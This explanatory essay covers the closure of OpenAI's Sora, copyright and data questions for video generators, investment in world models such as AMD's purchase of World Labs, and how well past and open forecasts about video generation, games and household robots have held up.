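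Explaining why OpenAI shut down Sora, a spokesperson told CBS News in *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* that the company was focusing its work as "compute demand grows", and that the Sora team would continue its research on world simulation for robotics. According to a later Wall Street Journal account, summarized in Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products, and neither Sora's bills nor its legal problems were decisive.

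These explanations are compatible. An hour of chip time can cost the same whether it produces software or a joke video, but businesses will usually pay more for the software. A company short of chips may therefore drop a working video product, especially once users are losing interest. Better coding models could slow progress in video generation by making chips more valuable for coding.

Google, Runway and ByteDance continued to release new video generators, so one company's decision doesn't show that nobody wants AI video. Sora may also return. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) relays a report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI was discussing access to Sora with a film-making start-up. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora's research.

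The closure does affect how people should word and check forecasts. The forecast "A company will sell ten-minute clips by 2028" could turn out false because of the market, even if several laboratories can make such clips. The closure also makes past results harder to check, because several of the physics tests relied on Sora 2 and researchers outside OpenAI can't rerun them without access to it.

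### Footage and the right to use it

Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video, or about 307 million hours. Tencent's team started with a little over 10 million hours for its generator, so a developer with access to all of YouTube would have roughly 30 times as much raw footage. If developers tripled the amount they used every year, that margin would last about three years. It would last longer if they trained on the same clips more than once, and people keep uploading new ones. A shortage of ordinary footage by 2030 is possible, but far less certain than the present shortage of robot data.

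Legal access to training video is more limited. Google owns YouTube, while its competitors must get permission from rights holders or risk a lawsuit. Some disputes concern only a generator's output and don't restrict its training data. Creative Bloq's *What does OpenAI's Sora shutdown mean for the future of AI video?* reports that after the Motion Picture Association complained about Sora 2, OpenAI began requiring rights holders' consent before users could generate protected characters.

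In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney over both the copies it used for training and the pictures it produced. The same month, a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. If courts treat films similarly, developers will be able to keep training on video but will have to pay for legitimate copies, which would favour the largest companies.

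Film studios are willing to negotiate. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that Disney agreed in December 2025 to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI and to license it more than 200 characters for three years, for Sora's users to include in their videos. The deal collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora, before any money had changed hands.

### Who is paying for world models

Investors became more interested in simulation while OpenAI was leaving consumer video. On 28 September 2026, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in stock. CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet* reports that the companies expect to complete the deal by the end of the year. World Labs was founded in 2024 and had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*.

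The price reflects AMD's plans more than World Labs' sales. AMD wants the research to guide the design of its future chips, and World Labs' co-founder, Fei-Fei Li, will become AMD's chief scientist. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* notes that both AMD and Nvidia had invested in the company's previous funding round. Chipmakers benefit if world models need a lot of computing power, so they have a reason to fund this research before it has many paying customers.

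Other buyers want simulators for their own use. The Indian Express, citing TechCrunch, reports that the carmaker Rivian has bought Third Dimension to test self-driving software, and that Amazon is in talks to buy Decart, which makes world models. Such owners can fund research through several unprofitable years, but they can also end it when their priorities change, as OpenAI did with Sora. The whole field is therefore unlikely to run out of money by 2030, though individual projects may stop with little warning.

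### Forecasts old enough to score

The best early forecasts come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues. In 2016, they asked 352 machine-learning researchers when various milestones would become feasible. Each researcher saw only a few of the milestones, so each median is based on a few dozen answers.

The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. This separates capability from demand, which is useful after the Sora episode, but it makes it hard to prove that a task is not yet feasible. If no robot has assembled every LEGO set, that may be because no laboratory thought the task was worth a year's work.

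| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a short video of a scene into a realistic video from a very different angle | 2028 | Early, arguably by 2023 |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Early: DeepMind's Agent57 did it in 2020 on the standard set of 57 games |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, using video of the screen | 2022 | Late: DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best, and it received data about the game's units |
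| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Late |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | Late 2024 | Late, as far as anyone has demonstrated |

The forecasts whose dates have passed include two about robots, which were too optimistic, and three about games, which had mixed results. None are about video. The table does include a video milestone that came earlier than forecast, but this is weak evidence that researchers were too cautious about video. The milestone's median date is 2028, so it could only be in the table by coming early.

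Even those five forecasts support only a weak conclusion. A median forecast should be too early about half the time and too late about half the time. If each of the five had an even chance of being too late, independently of the others, at least four would miss in the same direction three times in eight, and both robot forecasts would be too late one time in four. The forecasts also came from the same survey in the same year, so a shared misjudgment could have affected several of them.

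The survey's video milestone also doesn't closely match what people now mean by video generation. It starts from footage of a real scene, so a system can succeed by reconstructing that scene. The survey didn't ask when a model would make a film from a written prompt. Many people were surprised by how good such models became, but their surprise doesn't show when they had expected this progress, and people who weren't surprised had less reason to write about it.

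Brooks published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every January since. Many of his robot predictions give only an earliest date. For instance, he predicted that a laboratory robot able to get around almost any US home, including its steps and clutter, would appear no earlier than 2026.

A prediction of this kind can fail only if progress is faster than expected. Brooks would look equally right in 2027 whether capable household robots arrive in 2030 or 2100. His record can therefore show that he wasn't too pessimistic, but it can't rule out that he was too optimistic. He made a stronger prediction about dexterous robot hands by adding an end date. He expected them to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped they would by 2040.

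The chocolate factory's robot is weak evidence on the other side. It fits Levine's hope that robots would do useful work for real customers within a year or two, but he hadn't said how many robots or customers would count, so a single trial was almost enough to make him right.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

Several of these forecasts are still open. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has added a demanding one about film to Manifold, a site where users bet on future events.

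| Source | What would have to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's question on Manifold | An AI makes a full film from a prompt, roughly comparable to a big-budget studio film | Early 2028 |
| 2016 survey | A two-legged robot beats the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets | Median of 2028 |
| 2016 survey | An agent plays a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a human novice, after less than 10 minutes of play | Median of late 2028 |
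| Brooks, 2018 | A robot physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 |
| Levine, 2025 | A robot runs a household on its own | Median of 2030 |

The forecasting site Metaculus has well-known questions about general AI that include robots and games, but they are less useful here because they combine different abilities. Its question about the first general AI system resolves only when one system can pass a demanding conversation test and assemble a detailed model car, among other things. Forecasters are therefore predicting when AI will manage the hardest task, and they may disagree about which task that is.

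The robot forecast for the race could easily turn out to be too cautious, because running is a skill robots can learn well in hand-built simulators, and winning doesn't require dexterous hands. If the forecast is too cautious, the contrast between video and robots would look more like one between tasks that are easy to simulate and tasks that aren't.

The computer-game forecast also has a fair chance of being too cautious, given SIMA 2's results in unfamiliar games and GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. But "randomly chosen" is a strict condition. A fair judge would draw the game by lot from a large catalogue that includes fast action games, and keep that game even if the agent couldn't play it. Under the survey's wording, the agent's developers may train it on other games but not on the one drawn.

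Cost is unlikely to determine whether AI can make a film from a prompt. Alexander's example is a two-hour film, which would need 480 clips of 15 seconds and cost $504 to generate once at Google's current price. If each clip had an independent 99% chance of being good enough, all 480 would be good less than 1% of the time. The AI would therefore have to identify and replace its own bad clips, because the film has to come from a prompt, without an editor picking the best takes. Current AI judges are poor at this, as WorldReasonBench showed with videos of similar quality.

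Levine's forecast needs clearer criteria before anyone can score it, because a robot might run one tidy flat for an afternoon but fail in another home. One possible test would place the same model of robot in each of 20 ordinary homes for 30 days, using homes its developers had never visited. The residents would list the chores beforehand, including laundry, dishes and at least one job that depends on touch. The forecast would count as correct if the robot finished 95% of the chores without a remote operator and broke nothing that the residents cared about.
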